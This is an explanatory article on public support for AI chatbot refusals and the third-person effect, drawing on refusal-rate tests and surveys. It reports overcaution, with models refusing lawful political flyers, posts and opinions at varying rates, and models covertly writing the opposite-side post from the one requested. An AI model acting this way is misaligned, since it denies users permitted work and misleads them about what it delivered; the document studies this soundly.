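# Public attitudes toward AI refusals and the third-person effect

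## AI refusals and the third-person effect explained

Companies that build chatbots and image generators limit what those systems will produce. A refusal happens when a system declines all or part of a request because of a rule or its training rather than a lack of ability. Surveys in many countries find broad support for such limits, and one proposed explanation comes from research on older media. The third-person effect is the hypothesis that people expect newspapers, films and advertisements to influence others more than themselves, and that this expectation leads them to act, for example by supporting censorship. On this explanation, people want chatbots to refuse some requests for the sake of other users, whom they consider more easily influenced.

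A case from March 2026 shows what a refusal can look like. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, five times to write a flyer criticising King Vajiralongkorn for use at a protest in Thailand. It never wrote one. In one reply, it declined to criticise the king or "any head of state in a way that could put people at risk". But it wrote the flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump, and all five times when it was King Charles III. The researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address, outside the reach of Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy.

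The reply did not specify who was at risk, and it does not establish why the model refused. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable explanation of its behaviour, however confident they sound.

### How a refusal comes about

Most developers have a content policy, written rules on what their system may and may not produce. These rules tend to be broad. Google's terms forbid users to "engage in sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities", and the Chinese developer DeepSeek bars content that is "offensive" or "vulgar". Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compared the policies of eight developers. Seven had rules on hate speech, and none gave more than a vague reason for them. The eighth, xAI, which makes the Grok models, had no such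 rule.

Developers use training to turn a refusal policy into behaviour. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it barely filtered. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes two further steps. In the first step, the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with ideal answers, some of which are refusals. In the second, human reviewers or other models rank pairs of answers to the same request, and the model shifts toward the kind of answer they prefer. If reviewers keep preferring "I can't help with that" to a protest flyer, the model will learn to refuse requests for protest flyers, and perhaps similar requests. Developers rarely publish the instructions they give these reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the model's behaviour follows the written policy.

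Separate programs called filters can also check a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can add instructions too, as when a bank wants its customer-service chatbot to discuss only banking. Neither was needed for the refusal of the Thai flyer. The Board's researchers had switched off the optional filters in the cloud services they used to access the models, and their only standing instruction was to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly. The Board could not tell whether Anthropic had restricted the model deliberately or the model had absorbed a bias from its training data.

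### Kinds of refusal

El Touny condenses an earlier sixteen-category taxonomy that separates refusals because the model "should not" comply from refusals because it "cannot". Only the "should not" refusals concern content policy. A model "cannot" comply when, for example, it has no way to draw a picture or no information about last week, and these are limits of the product rather than deliberate restrictions.

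Several grounds for refusal fall on that side. The developer, or the business using the model, may have ruled the subject out. The request may break a law, with copyright the usual example. It may seek information that could be used to do harm. Answering may threaten someone's privacy even when it is legal, because a stalker could use the answer. The content may also be offensive because it is explicit, racist or gruesome. The list has no separate category for political material, although much of the public argument about refusals concerns it, or for refusals that protect the person asking. El Touny reports one such refusal, in which Google's Gemini declined to complete a learner's assignment and offered to explain the task instead.

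The grounds for refusal overlap in practice. Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise a published magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli project that used AI in the war in Gaza, citing "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without any warning. El Touny interprets Copilot's refusal as combining a developer's instruction, a precaution against dangerous information and protection from violent imagery. An observer could not tell from the refusal alone whom Microsoft meant to protect, if anyone.

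### How often AI systems refuse lawful requests

There is no single refusal rate for lawful but controversial requests, because the rate swings with what the user asks for. One early figure comes from Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, who call their test preliminary and its evidence anecdotal. They reviewed the policies of six chatbots and reported test results for five, having dropped the sixth because its output was unreliable. Each chatbot received 28 requests on subjects such as abortion, the origin of Covid-19 and transgender athletes. Ten asked for the arguments that people give for a view, and eighteen asked for a Facebook post defending one. On average the chatbots refused 41% of the requests. (Mchangama, in *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*, puts the number of prompts at 268; the published results cover 140.)

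Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues repeated the exercise in August and September 2025 with 64 requests to each of eight models. Grok 4 refused none of them, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba refused 47%. The simple average across the eight was about 17%, down from 41% in the earlier test. Part of that drop could reflect the different set of models, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in both tests, and their average fell from 49% to 19%. The size of this fall is uncertain because the list of requests had grown and the researchers put each request to each model only once, but the refusal rate fell for all three companies.

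A fall in outright refusals can also mean that models decline requests less openly. In a companion chapter to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University generated opinion questions from news headlines and asked models to argue each side. No model refused a request outright. But when asked for a social media post answering "no", the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time. Greene and Shapiro call this soft moderation. It counts as a partial refusal because the user did not get what they asked for, and a test that only checks for "I can't" will miss it.

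The newest figures are the Oversight Board's March 2026 figures, which cover 13,524 responses from ten models about leaders and governments in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising authority, and the other five do not.

| What the user asked for | Test | Average share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that people give for a contested view | Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024 | 6% |
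| The same | Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, 2025 | 6% |
| A Facebook post defending a contested view | Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024 | 61% |
| The same | Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, 2025 | 23% |
| A critical flyer or satirical poem, permissive places | Oversight Board, 2026 | 14% |
| The same, restrictive places | Oversight Board, 2026 | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government | Oversight Board, 2026 | 41% |
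| An argument for, or satire endorsing, violence against them | Oversight Board, 2026 | 92–94% |

Models refuse far more readily when the output looks ready for an audience. The chatbots of 2024 nearly always answered when asked what people say against the participation of transgender women in women's sport, but most refused to write a Facebook post making the same case. Four of the five would write the post for the opposite side. In the Board's test, nearly all the models that refused anything also turned down flyers more often than poems. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if developers worried about how the output might affect third persons who read it.

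Refusals to give opinions do not fit this pattern. The models withheld opinions in 41% of cases, even though an opinion goes only to the person who asked. The Board guesses that some developers have tuned their models to avoid accusations of political bias. Some of the difference also comes from how refusals were counted. The Board treated an even-handed answer to a yes-or-no question as a refusal, whereas Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accepted a reply about transgender athletes that used 92 of its 147 words to rebut the arguments the user had requested.

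### Davison's hypothesis

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison published the hypothesis in 1983, in an article called *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, but it began with a puzzle he came across in 1949 or 1950. He learned that during the Second World War, Japanese forces had aimed leaflets at Black American soldiers at Iwo Jima, telling them that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender or desert. Nothing indicated that the soldiers took notice, but commanders withdrew the unit the next day, and a reshuffle of its officers followed. This does not prove that the leaflets caused either change, but if they had any effect, it was on the officers, who expected them to influence the soldiers.

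Some years later Davison interviewed West German journalists about the influence of the press on foreign policy and asked how much editorials affected readers. A common answer was that editorials had little effect on people like the journalist and Davison, but "the ordinary reader is likely to be influenced quite a lot". The journalists could offer no evidence for this.

Davison added four informal surveys, each of 25 to 35 people. Respondents thought that a theme in a campaign for governor affected other New York voters more than it affected them. They thought the same about the results of early presidential primaries and the messages of a presidential campaign. In the remaining survey, respondents believed that television advertising affected other children more than it had once affected them.

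The resulting hypothesis has two parts, and one can be true without the other. Third-person perception is the belief that some content influences others more than oneself. The third-person effect, as the term is used here, is the further claim that this perception leads people to act, such as by supporting a restriction. The four surveys asked about influence but not about what respondents would do in response, so in 1983 the claim about action rested on stories like that of Iwo Jima. Davison wrote cautiously that the impact people expect "may lead them to take some action". He also held that people overestimate the influence on others, which is a separate claim because those who perceive a difference might be right.

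Researchers measure presumed influence by asking a person two questions about the same content: how much would it affect you, and how much would it affect other people? Subtracting one answer from the other gives the self-other gap:

self-other gap = presumed influence on others − presumed influence on oneself

Suppose people rate a message's influence on themselves and on others from 1 to 7. Someone who answers 2 for herself and 5 for others about a political advertisement has a gap of +3. A positive gap is called third-person perception. If she answers 5 for herself and 3 for others about an anti-smoking campaign, her gap is −2. This is first-person perception, which usually occurs when being influenced seems desirable. Psychologists noticed it as early as 1988, when participants who saw a violent message thought others were more affected, while those who saw a public service announcement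 thought they themselves were.

The gap between the two answers doesn't show how high they are. A person who answers 1 for herself and 3 for others has the same gap as a person who answers 5 and 7, but only the second believes that the content influences her substantially too. If support for restrictions is strongest among people like her, who think both they and others are influenced, researchers call this a second-person effect. Such people include themselves among those influenced, so it would be wrong to describe them as looking down on a gullible public.

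### Swayed audiences, vulnerable users and misusers

People's worries about AI can involve others in quite different roles. When Claude Opus 4.1 refused to write a flyer against the Chinese government for the Oversight Board, it warned that such material might put individuals at risk, be "inflammatory or escalate tension", and "be used in ways I cannot predict or control". These worries are about different people, whether or not they caused the refusal.

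In one role, other people are an audience who read the flyer or the Facebook post and come to believe or do something because of it. This is the role they play in Davison's examples, where the leaflets, editorials and campaign messages were all aimed at people somebody thought persuadable.

Another is the vulnerable user, who asks the chatbot for something and is harmed by the answer. A teenager might get advice on extreme dieting, or a person in distress might get a graphic account of a massacre. Wanting the system to refuse such users is paternalism, which means limiting what people may do or see for their own good, without their consent. The hypothesis arguably covers this, because Davison included messages that nobody intended as persuasion and counted effects on behaviour as well as on attitudes. Later researchers have also applied his idea to violent television and pornography. Still,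 harm and influence differ. Images of war can traumatise a person without changing their opinions, and someone may want an age check only because some users are children.

Someone who misuses a chatbot has an aim before opening it and uses the output as a tool. The people harmed are third parties who may never see what the system wrote. Believing that a few people are malicious is enough reason to oppose instructions for a weapon, even for someone who thinks nobody is gullible. A survey respondent may well think "I would never misuse this, but others might", and on a questionnaire that can look like third-person perception. However, the respondent is presuming a difference in intentions, while the third-person hypothesis is about presumed influence.

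Strong public opposition to weapons instructions or deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes of real people) is therefore not by itself evidence for the third-person explanation. Deepfakes are the harder case because they can harm both the people they depict and the people who see them. A fake sexual image wrongs the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. A fake speech on the eve of an election does most of its damage by deceiving voters. A respondent who supports banning deepfakes could have either harm in mind, or both.

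Refusals to write political slogans can be just as hard to classify. In Gizmodo's *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant*, a journalist asked chatbots for a chant in support of the US immigration enforcement agency. Google's and Meta's chatbots wrote one, but ChatGPT and Claude declined, and Claude cited possible harm to vulnerable communities. Those communities are neither the user nor the people who would chant it, but the chant could presumably hurt them only by influencing the people chanting. One way to separate worry about influence from worry about direct harm is to imagine that everyone else is exactly as hard to influence as oneself. That ought to reduce fear of propaganda but not fear of a homemade weapon.

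### How a refusal differs from media censorship

Research on the third-person effect developed through studies of content that already existed. In a study of rap music, for instance, participants could hear the lyrics before they estimated the effect on themselves and on others. When a chatbot refuses a request, there is no content to see, and the same request could have led to a mild post or a vicious one. People who say the chatbot should refuse have to imagine the content, so their estimate of its influence will depend a good deal on how the survey describes it.

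When a chatbot refuses a request, the person denied the content is the one who asked for it. A television viewer may come across a violent film by accident, but a chatbot's answer goes, at first, only to the user who requested it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama conclude that rules on hate speech should be looser for chatbots than for social media, and that most limits should apply at the point of publication. Their argument is weaker for the Facebook posts in their own test, which a user could publish within seconds. Even so, any audience the content might sway is one step further away than with a broadcast, and wanting to restrict it is more clearly a preference about what someone else may have. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this an external preference, as opposed to a preference about what one gets oneself. With chatbots, the same person can have both kinds of preference and find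 that they conflict, since anyone who supports refusals may later have a request refused.

Finally, a company usually decides what an AI refuses, whereas older disputes about censorship mostly concerned a state or a broadcaster. Constitutional and human rights guarantees of free expression do not normally bind private developers, and, as Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama acknowledge, developers have their own freedom of expression and business interests. Their choices differ widely. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive places, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. A user who dislikes one company's refusals can often try another company's model, although El Touny asks what happens to someone whose country or employer offers only Copilot. Hundreds of products may also run on one model and inherit its refusals without their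 users knowing.

Governments still influence some refusals. In the 2025 test, the only models that refused even to list arguments came from China, and they did so on subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. Developers elsewhere have more freedom. They could replace some refusals with settings that let each user choose limits for their own use, and Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama suggest something similar. A developer that keeps one rule for everybody faces a question of legitimacy, which is whether people have reason to accept its rules even where they disagree with them. Public support might help give a company that legitimacy, but a psychological explanation of why people support a refusal doesn't establish whether their support justifies it.

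## How much restriction of AI output the public supports

In October 2024, the polling company YouGov and its partners conducted the broadest survey of what people would let AI produce, covering 33 countries. They ran it for The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank whose researchers also tested how often chatbots refuse. Angele Latham, a journalist who covered the results, puts the number of respondents at over 52,000. Most of the questions were about ordinary speech and followed up a 2021 survey. The new ones were about generative AI and covered four kinds of output: content that offends religious beliefs, content that offends minorities, insults to the national flag, and deepfakes of politicians.

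In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI produce content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag. Deepfakes of politicians had the least support, with no more than 38% approval in any country. Mchangama, who directs the think tank, gives these figures in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an essay for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. In the United States, 21.5% would tolerate such deepfakes, according to Reason's *Survey*. The think tank campaigns against limits on such content, so it has no obvious interest in overstating public demand for them, although an alarming result can also help a campaign.

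Respondents were much more tolerant when AI was not involved. Average support for free speech across the think tank's questions ranged from 54% to 88% by country. In the full survey report, *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*, Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025) note that support is lower and more divided for statements that offend minorities or one's own religion. Mchangama told Latham that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but "a much smaller share" would allow it through AI-generated content. The drop also looks large for speech that offends one's religion, which 80% of Donald Trump's voters and 74% of Kamala Harris's would tolerate. Fewer than half of Americans supported AI content of that sort, so the gap is at least 24 percentage points if voters resemble the rest of the sample.

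If the gap is real, people must object to more than the content itself, because a joke about a prophet is equally offensive whether a person or a chatbot writes it. They may fear how much of it AI could produce, or they may feel that a machine's output doesn't deserve the protection a person's remark does. But some of the gap may come from wording. Mchangama writes of people who "supported" AI generating such content and who "expressed approval" of deepfakes, while the American figure of 21.5% is for "tolerance". These attitudes differ, since someone can disapprove of a deepfake of a politician and still think that AI should be allowed to make it.

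A country's tolerance of AI-generated speech does not simply follow from its tolerance of speech in general. According to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*, India and Pakistan were among the countries most permissive toward AI-generated speech, and Japan and France were among the least. But in the ranking for free speech in general, India came 24th out of 33 and Pakistan 29th, behind both France (14th) and Japan (20th). Enthusiasm for AI may matter more than general support for free speech.

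Opposition to deepfakes can also reflect concern for the person depicted. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (August 2025) reported that 84% of Americans wanted individuals protected from the unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. The same concern may explain some of the opposition to political deepfakes.

### AI compared with social media

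The Future of Free Speech also asked who should regulate what AI produces. Joint regulation by governments and technology companies was the most popular answer in every country except Taiwan. In the United States, 53% supported government regulation of AI-generated speech. Larger shares of respondents wanted no regulation, or regulation by the companies alone, for social media than for AI.

The preference for leaving social media to the companies was even stronger in 2021. Skaaning and Krishnarajan, in *Who cares about free speech*, found that people in two-thirds of the countries they surveyed wanted the companies to regulate content by themselves. They also found that answers shifted depending on whether the question mentioned fake news or the repression of free speech, so any single percentage on the subject, including those for AI, may partly reflect how the question was worded.

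A second survey from October 2024 supports the contrast. For the Reuters Institute's *What do people want?*, the polling company Ipsos asked about 2,000 people in each of eight countries whether platforms or national governments should set content policies. For social media, search engines, video networks and messaging apps, between 61% and 63% chose the platforms. For generative AI, 48% chose the platforms and 39% chose governments. In Germany, the UK and the US, between 43% and 51% chose governments for AI. The institute suggests that people may view generative AI more negatively generally, or may want government more involved when a technology is new. Both surveys relied largely on online panels, which tend to miss people who are rarely online. But two polling organisations found the same difference between AI and social media in the same month using different questions, so it is unlikely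 that one questionnaire produced it.

It is harder to say whether people also want less content removed from social media than from AI. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, published in 2024 by Franziska Pradel, Jan Zilinsky, Spyros Kosmidis and Yannis Theocharis, reports a well-known set of American experiments which suggest that demand for removal is low. According to Dirck de Kleer's summary, participants saw a randomly chosen post that was either free of toxic language, rude, hostile to a group, or a threat of violence, and then said what the company should do about it, from nothing to suspending the account. Compared with the non-toxic post, rude and hostile posts raised support for action only a little. Threats raised it by about 42 percentage points, and by more when the targets were LGBTQ people than when they were billionaires.

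Other evidence suggests stronger support for removal. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed people in ten countries a hateful post modelled on an example from X's content guidelines. They found widespread support for intervention, which hardly varied with the group attacked. In another ten-country survey, described in the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, 79% of respondents wanted incitement to violence removed and only 17% thought users should be free to post offensive content criticising certain groups.

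Nationality explains some of the disagreement. Americans were more permissive in the Oxford survey, where 63% wanted incitement removed and 29% would allow the offensive posts. Severity also matters, since even the Americans in Pradel and colleagues' experiments wanted action against threats. Participants in those experiments read a specific rude or intolerant message, which they may have found milder than they would have imagined, while respondents to the 33-country survey had only a description to judge. The lower demand for removing posts than for blocking AI output therefore does not prove that people hold AI to a stricter standard. Responses about who should regulate allow a fairer comparison, because the same people answered that question about both technologies.

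In the Oxford survey, only 29% of Americans would let social media users post offensive criticism of groups. Yet in The Future of Free Speech's 33-country survey, 76% of Trump's supporters and 54% of Harris's would tolerate speech that offends minorities. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Oxford question was about what users may post on a platform, while the other survey's questions were partly about what a government may prevent. A person can believe that a remark should be legal and that a company should still decline to carry it. Since most chatbot refusals are a company's decision, polls about free speech in law probably understate how many people would accept them.

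### What people want from a service they choose

The most detailed academic evidence comes from *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), which surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four criteria were "for you when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The safety criterion was that the service has measures to stop the AI from "generating or promoting illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", which comes closer to describing a refusal policy than anything in the other surveys.

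| Criterion for choosing an AI service | Mean, United States | Mean, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Safety ranked first in Germany and second in the United States. The ranking is more informative than the levels of support, because people tend to call any desirable feature important when they don't have to give anything up for it. Support for safety was well ahead of support for using AI to promote an improved picture of society, so respondents were not endorsing every kind of intervention in what a model produces.

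Jungherr and Rauchfleisch then estimated how each respondent characteristic related to the ratings, holding the others constant. Women rated safety 0.51 points higher than men on the seven-point scale, and the difference was larger in the United States than in Germany. The authors link this difference to women's greater exposure to online harm such as harassment. If they are right, many women who want limits are thinking of their own safety. People who used AI more often also rated all four criteria as more important, so the demand for limits does not come mainly from people who have never tried AI.

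In this study, people who cared more about free speech rated safety measures as slightly more important. This is surprising because studies of social media have often found that people who care strongly about free speech resist moderation. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of support for free speech went with 0.08 more points of importance for safety, so the most committed supporters would rate safety about half a point higher than the least committed. The association was stronger in Germany than in the United States. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech, and so may not give it the same privilege.

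That reading would also explain why Americans in the 33-country survey would let a person, but not AI, insult the flag. But it doesn't describe the whole public. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that American voters polled in May 2025 split evenly on whether AI is fundamentally different from other forms of speech and needs different regulation. In the same poll, 42% agreed that AI is a tool that helps people exercise their freedom of speech.

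A simpler explanation for the result is that the two attitudes never conflicted. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked what people look for when they pick a service for themselves. Someone can want a film service without horror films without thinking that others should be unable to watch them, and a firm believer in free speech can likewise prefer a cautious chatbot. The safety criterion also included illegal content, which many supporters of free speech are willing to restrict. The result may also partly reflect a general tendency to give high ratings, since supporters of free speech rated accuracy and reducing bias higher as well, and the association with accuracy was more than twice as strong as the one with safety.

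The wording also limits what the high safety ratings can show about third-person perception. A respondent who gives safety a 7 may worry that a chatbot will give her dangerous medical advice, may be choosing something her children will use, or may prefer a company that takes care not to help criminals. Only some of these concerns are about other people, and only some of those involve other people being easily influenced. The ratings show that people value safety measures in a product, not that they want everybody to have the same limits.

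### Free speech against protection from deception

Polls that make people choose between free speech and protection produce much less agreement. For FIRE's poll of May 2025, the company Morning Consult asked 2,005 registered voters whether it matters more in politics to protect free speech even if some deceptive content gets through, or to stop deceptive content even at the expense of speech that the US Constitution would otherwise protect. Two weeks earlier, for Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), RMG Research had asked a broader question that didn't mention AI. Voters chose between "protecting free speech so that all voices and opinions can be heard" and "limiting free speech to prevent the spread of misinformation". The Pew Research Center, whose 2025 results appear in Reason (2025), asked whether people agreed that the government, or technology companies,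 should restrict false information online even if this limits freedom of information.

| Question put to Americans in 2025 | Favour free speech | Favour restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech for all voices, or limits against misinformation (Napolitan News Service) | 79% | 13% |
| Free speech in politics, or stopping deceptive content (FIRE) | 47% | 37% |
| Government should restrict false information (Pew) | not offered as a choice | 51% |
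| Technology companies should restrict false information (Pew) | not offered as a choice | 60% |

The results differ because the pollsters described different things, and each description made one answer easier to give, not because opinion moved this far within a few months. The Napolitan question attached an appealing purpose to free speech and called the alternative "limiting free speech". Pew's statement put the harm first and mentioned the downside of restriction afterwards. FIRE gave a downside for both options and got the closest result. Pew also found more support for restrictions by companies than by the government. Support for both had fallen since 2023, when it was 55% for the government and 65% for companies.

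FIRE's poll also suggests that many people have no settled view on whether free speech or protection from misinformation matters more. When people judged the two priorities separately, large majorities accepted both. According to FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025), 77% thought free speech should be the government's main priority in making laws about AI, and 74% thought it more important to protect people from misinformation than to protect free speech. At least 51% must therefore have agreed with both statements. When forced to choose, 47% put free speech first and 37% put protection from misinformation first. Mchangama's essay on the 33-country survey gives the second figure as 41%, but that number comes from a separate question.

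The size of these majorities also depends on how FIRE counted them. FIRE has reported support for prioritizing free speech as 77%, 63%, and, in *Americans worry about AI in politics*, 39%. The figures presumably differ in how much weak agreement they include. The 39% and the 41% look like the committed groups on either side, which would leave many voters who lean toward whichever value they were just asked about.

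Newer polls also find both worry about AI and attachment to free speech. English, Posthofen and colleagues, of YouGov, drew on surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, mostly from September and December 2025. They asked whether it was more important for governments to "put effective regulations in place", even if this slows AI down, or for the technology to develop freely. A majority in every country chose regulation, including Spain, where people were most positive about AI. The question did not mention content, so someone worried about jobs or privacy would have given the same answer as someone worried about propaganda.

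In FIRE's January 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating human expression that uses AI (FIRE, 2026). Some of the concern about regulation comes from distrust of those who would regulate. The poll also found that 92% considered it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when they regulate AI, although a person who wants strict limits could easily agree.

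By May 2026, some pollsters were asking about disclosure, a milder remedy than restriction. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% of 1,000 respondents wanted political campaigns to disclose every use of AI in writing or generating their messages, while 3.5% opposed any requirement. A disclosure rule still lets campaigns use AI to write messages and lets voters judge them, so support for disclosure does not imply support for chatbots that refuse to write them. Respondents who support "regulation" in a general poll may have a rule this mild in mind.

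### What the questions leave out

Most of these polls are about kinds of content or who should regulate, and hardly any describe a refusal. Someone who says that AI should not insult the flag may be picturing an image that spreads to millions of people rather than a student who wants an example for an essay on protest. Respondents aren't told who is making the request, why, or how many harmless requests a rule would also block. They are usually judging a rule for people in general rather than imagining their own request being refused.

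The questions also use broad terms. "Harmful" can mean a cruel joke or instructions for building a bomb, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's safety criterion covers both. Someone who wants only the bomb instructions blocked could still give a high score. A mean of 5.65 is therefore little help to a developer deciding which requests its model should refuse.

Few pollsters offer people the option of setting their own limits, but the Reuters Institute did so for privacy. For generative AI, 48% wanted platforms to allow only strong privacy settings, and almost as many wanted users to choose their own. People may care less about strangers' privacy choices than about offensive content, but the nearly even split shows that general support for protection can shrink when people are offered a personal setting.

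The largest omission from the polls is people's reasons for their answers. Suppose four people say that AI should not produce content that offends religion. The first thinks it would turn others against believers, the second would be hurt to read it, the third thinks machines have no right to mock anyone, and the fourth distrusts everything AI companies make. A pollster would record four identical answers, but only the first person's reason fits the third-person explanation.

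A few surveys come closer to asking why people oppose some AI content. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, asked people in six countries which values AI regulation should protect. Respondents mentioned religious beliefs and local traditions least often, though these were more prominent in Brazil, South Africa and the United States. Support for AI content that offends religion is nonetheless low, which suggests that many people who reject such content are not mainly trying to defend religion. The comparison is loose because the two findings come from surveys of different sets of countries.

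The Reuters Institute asked people in eight countries whether they were concerned that information on each type of platform, including AI chatbots, was politically biased. It asked separately about "information you see" and "information other people see". Concern did not differ between the two in any country, although the third-person hypothesis might lead one to expect more concern about what others see. When asked about the overall effects of platforms, people did rate the effect on themselves as modestly better than the effect on society.

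This counts against the idea that people always worry more about others, but it does not directly test presumed influence. Someone can be annoyed by bias in her own news without believing it sways her, and equally concerned about bias in other people's news because she thinks it does sway them. Her two answers would match even though she thinks bias influences other people much more than it influences her.

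## The view that people restrict AI to protect other users

In his 1983 article, Davison remarked that censors seldom admit to being harmed by what they ban. A film censor watches the scenes she cuts and believes they did her no harm, so she presumably cuts them because she thinks they would harm other viewers. McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017) make a similar argument in *Thinking about the media*, a review of research on how people perceive the media. They argue that censors willingly expose themselves to harmful content to protect others, so they presumably consider themselves at least partly immune.

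People who favour the third-person explanation can apply it to a poll respondent who thinks a chatbot should refuse to write in praise of extreme dieting. On this account, she doesn't expect such writing to harm her, and if she did, she could avoid it by not asking for it. She wants a refusal policy because it controls what other people get, which her own restraint can't do. The explanation is appealing largely because it accounts for why people want limits on a service that they could use carefully or not use at all.

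Shah, Faber and Youn (1999) write in *Susceptibility and Severity* that censors defend their decisions as protection for the "helpless" and often consider themselves morally superior to the people they protect. Communication researchers use the term "strong paternalism" for the underlying assumption that people cannot cope with media content by themselves and that only society can protect them from it.

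### Why other people seem easier to influence

Davison's article also describes two 1945 surveys that were larger than his own informal ones. The Opinion Research Corporation asked Americans whether the mass killing of Jews in Europe had changed their attitudes toward Jews in the United States. Nearly four in five said it had not, according to the passage that Monck (2007) quotes in *The Third Person Effect*. But in one of the surveys, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change. The two answers are compatible if those who expected change were thinking of the remaining fifth. Still, researchers have since found the same pattern with television violence, pornography, advertising, video games and election coverage, in more than a dozen countries.

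The most common explanation for the self-other gap is self-enhancement, people's tendency to judge themselves in ways that protect their self-esteem. Someone who says that a cigarette advertisement works on her admits to a weakness, but saying that it works on other people makes her seem discerning. If self-enhancement produces the gap, the gap should shrink or reverse when being influenced by a message reflects well on a person.

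Some evidence fits this prediction. In a 1992 study described by Shah and colleagues, Gunther and Thorson found that participants thought product advertisements affected others more than themselves, but saw no such difference for public service announcements. The gap was also smaller for product advertisements that aroused more positive emotion. Other results fit less well. McLeod, Wise and Perryman mention hospital workers who thought posters about handwashing affected other people more than themselves. The workers may have believed they already washed their hands enough, which would also be a way of thinking well of themselves. But if self-enhancement can produce a gap in either direction, the explanation is difficult to test.

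The fundamental attribution error can also lead people to believe that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. This error is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Suppose a woman sees an advertisement for a casino and discounts its promises because she knows the casino wants her money. She cannot observe another viewer doing the same, so she underestimates how well he understands the sales pitch. If he then visits the casino, she concludes that the advertisement worked because he is gullible, whereas she would attribute her own visit to a circumstance such as a friend's birthday. She can reach this conclusion without feeling superior to him, because she knows more about her own reasons than about his.

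People also seem to assume that the more others are exposed to a message, the more it affects them. Researchers call this the "magic bullet" model because it treats a message as striking a passive audience directly. In a 1999 study by Eveland and colleagues, respondents estimated how rap and death metal lyrics would affect various groups. Their beliefs about how much a group listened to such music explained these estimates better than how different the group seemed from themselves. This counts against self-enhancement as the full explanation, since vanity alone should lead people to expect the largest effects on those least like them, whether or not those people hear the music. Reid and Hogg later found that both processes may operate, with differences from oneself mattering only when a group seemed likely to use the content.

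In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland (2001) fitted separate statistical models to people's estimates of how messages affect others and how they affect themselves. The estimates for others followed the magic bullet pattern, while the estimates for themselves followed a more complex model in which a message's effect depended on other conditions. The self-other gap may therefore arise because people apply a simpler theory of influence to others than to themselves.

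People can also have sensible reasons to believe that media sway others. Tal-Or and Tsfati argue that people have trouble noticing when media change their own minds. Someone who feels unaffected by advertising can still see how much companies spend on it and infer that it must work on somebody.

Researchers have not agreed on which mechanism matters most, but experiments suggest that the gap between perceived effects on oneself and on others can be changed and is hard to eliminate. The gap shrank when Shen and colleagues asked participants to name similarities between themselves and the average person, and it grew when they asked for differences. In an experiment by David, Liu and Myser, the gap persisted even though the researchers had told participants about its self-serving origins.

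### From a belief about others to support for a ban

People can think that a message sways others without wanting it banned. Someone may believe that jingles easily persuade others to switch brands of soap and see no reason for a law, because switching soap harms nobody. Shah and colleagues therefore separate susceptibility, how likely a message is to affect someone, from severity, how bad the effect would be. They take the distinction from protection motivation theory, which psychologists developed to explain precautions such as giving up smoking. In that theory, each judgement adds to a person's motivation to act against a danger. Shah and colleagues extend the theory from precautions people take for themselves to restrictions they want for everyone.

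They tested the idea on 194 adults recruited at shopping malls in a large midwestern American city in the winter of 1996. The questionnaire covered advertising for cigarettes, liquor, beer, casinos and lotteries. Respondents thought others were more susceptible to the advertisements than they were and would suffer more severe effects. Both differences were related to willingness to censor the advertising.

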